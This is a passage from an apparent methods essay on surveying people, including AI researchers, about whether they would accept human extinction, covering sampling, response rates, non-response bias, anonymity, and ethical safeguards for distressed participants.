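Participants could also recruit others they know. In respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, each participant gets a few coupons to pass on. Analysts give less weight to people with many acquaintances in the group, because they are more likely to be recruited. The method works only if members know one another as members, so it would miss someone who has never told a colleague that he would accept extinction.

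### Recruiting AI researchers

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the team surveyed AI researchers in 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. They promised payment, sent many reminders and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. A similar survey by another team got 4%. A study with 2,160 participants would need 14,400 invitations at a 15% response rate and 54,000 at 4%, which is far more people than AI Impacts could find. A more realistic study would drop the dates and test only whether it matters that happy AI systems remain, which would take about 1,080 replies.

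AI Impacts argues convincingly that non-response did little to distort its main result, the median estimate of the risk, because researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. But missing a few unusual people can change a small percentage a great deal, even though it barely moves a median. Suppose 7% of AI researchers would accept extinction. If those researchers are half as likely as their colleagues to reply, the survey will show 3.6%, and if they are twice as likely, it will show 13%.

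Those who reply may also be guarded. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* warns that direct questions can understate attitudes that people don't want to be associated with. An engineer at a well-known laboratory has good reason to worry about a leak. List experiments would protect him, but they need more participants than AI Impacts managed to invite. The researcher could promise not to ask for his employer or job title, and could match his two interviews using a code the engineer makes up. Some people will forget their codes, so their retests can't be matched to their first interviews.

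### Asking people who are distressed

Some participants will find the vignettes upsetting, especially the one in which their family is killed next year. Others may say that humanity should end because they are depressed and don't want to live. For them, a question about extinction may be close to a question about suicide. Reviews have generally found that asking people about suicidal thoughts doesn't make them more common. That is reassuring, but the studies reviewed didn't ask people to imagine everyone they love dying.

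The ethics board for the Chinese survey by Coleman and colleagues judged the risk to be minimal partly because participation was anonymous. Anonymity is harder to maintain in a retest, since the researcher must be able to find people again. But if participation is fully anonymous, nobody can contact a participant who writes that he is planning to kill himself. Every participant should therefore see a helpline number, whatever they answer, and somebody should read the written reasons daily if the survey company can pass on a message.

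Participants also need to know what they are agreeing to, which conflicts with the vague invitations that AI Impacts used to avoid attracting people with strong views. The invitation could mention only "the future of technology", and the consent page could then tell participants that the survey describes the death of humanity and may mention their own families. People who leave after reading this may be more anxious than those who stay, so the researcher should report how many left.

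She should first try the vignettes on a few dozen people, asking them to think aloud, as AI Impacts did. The next day, she should ask them how they feel. If the version about their family next year leaves several of them badly upset, she should drop it, even though that version would best show whether Marta had her sons in mind.
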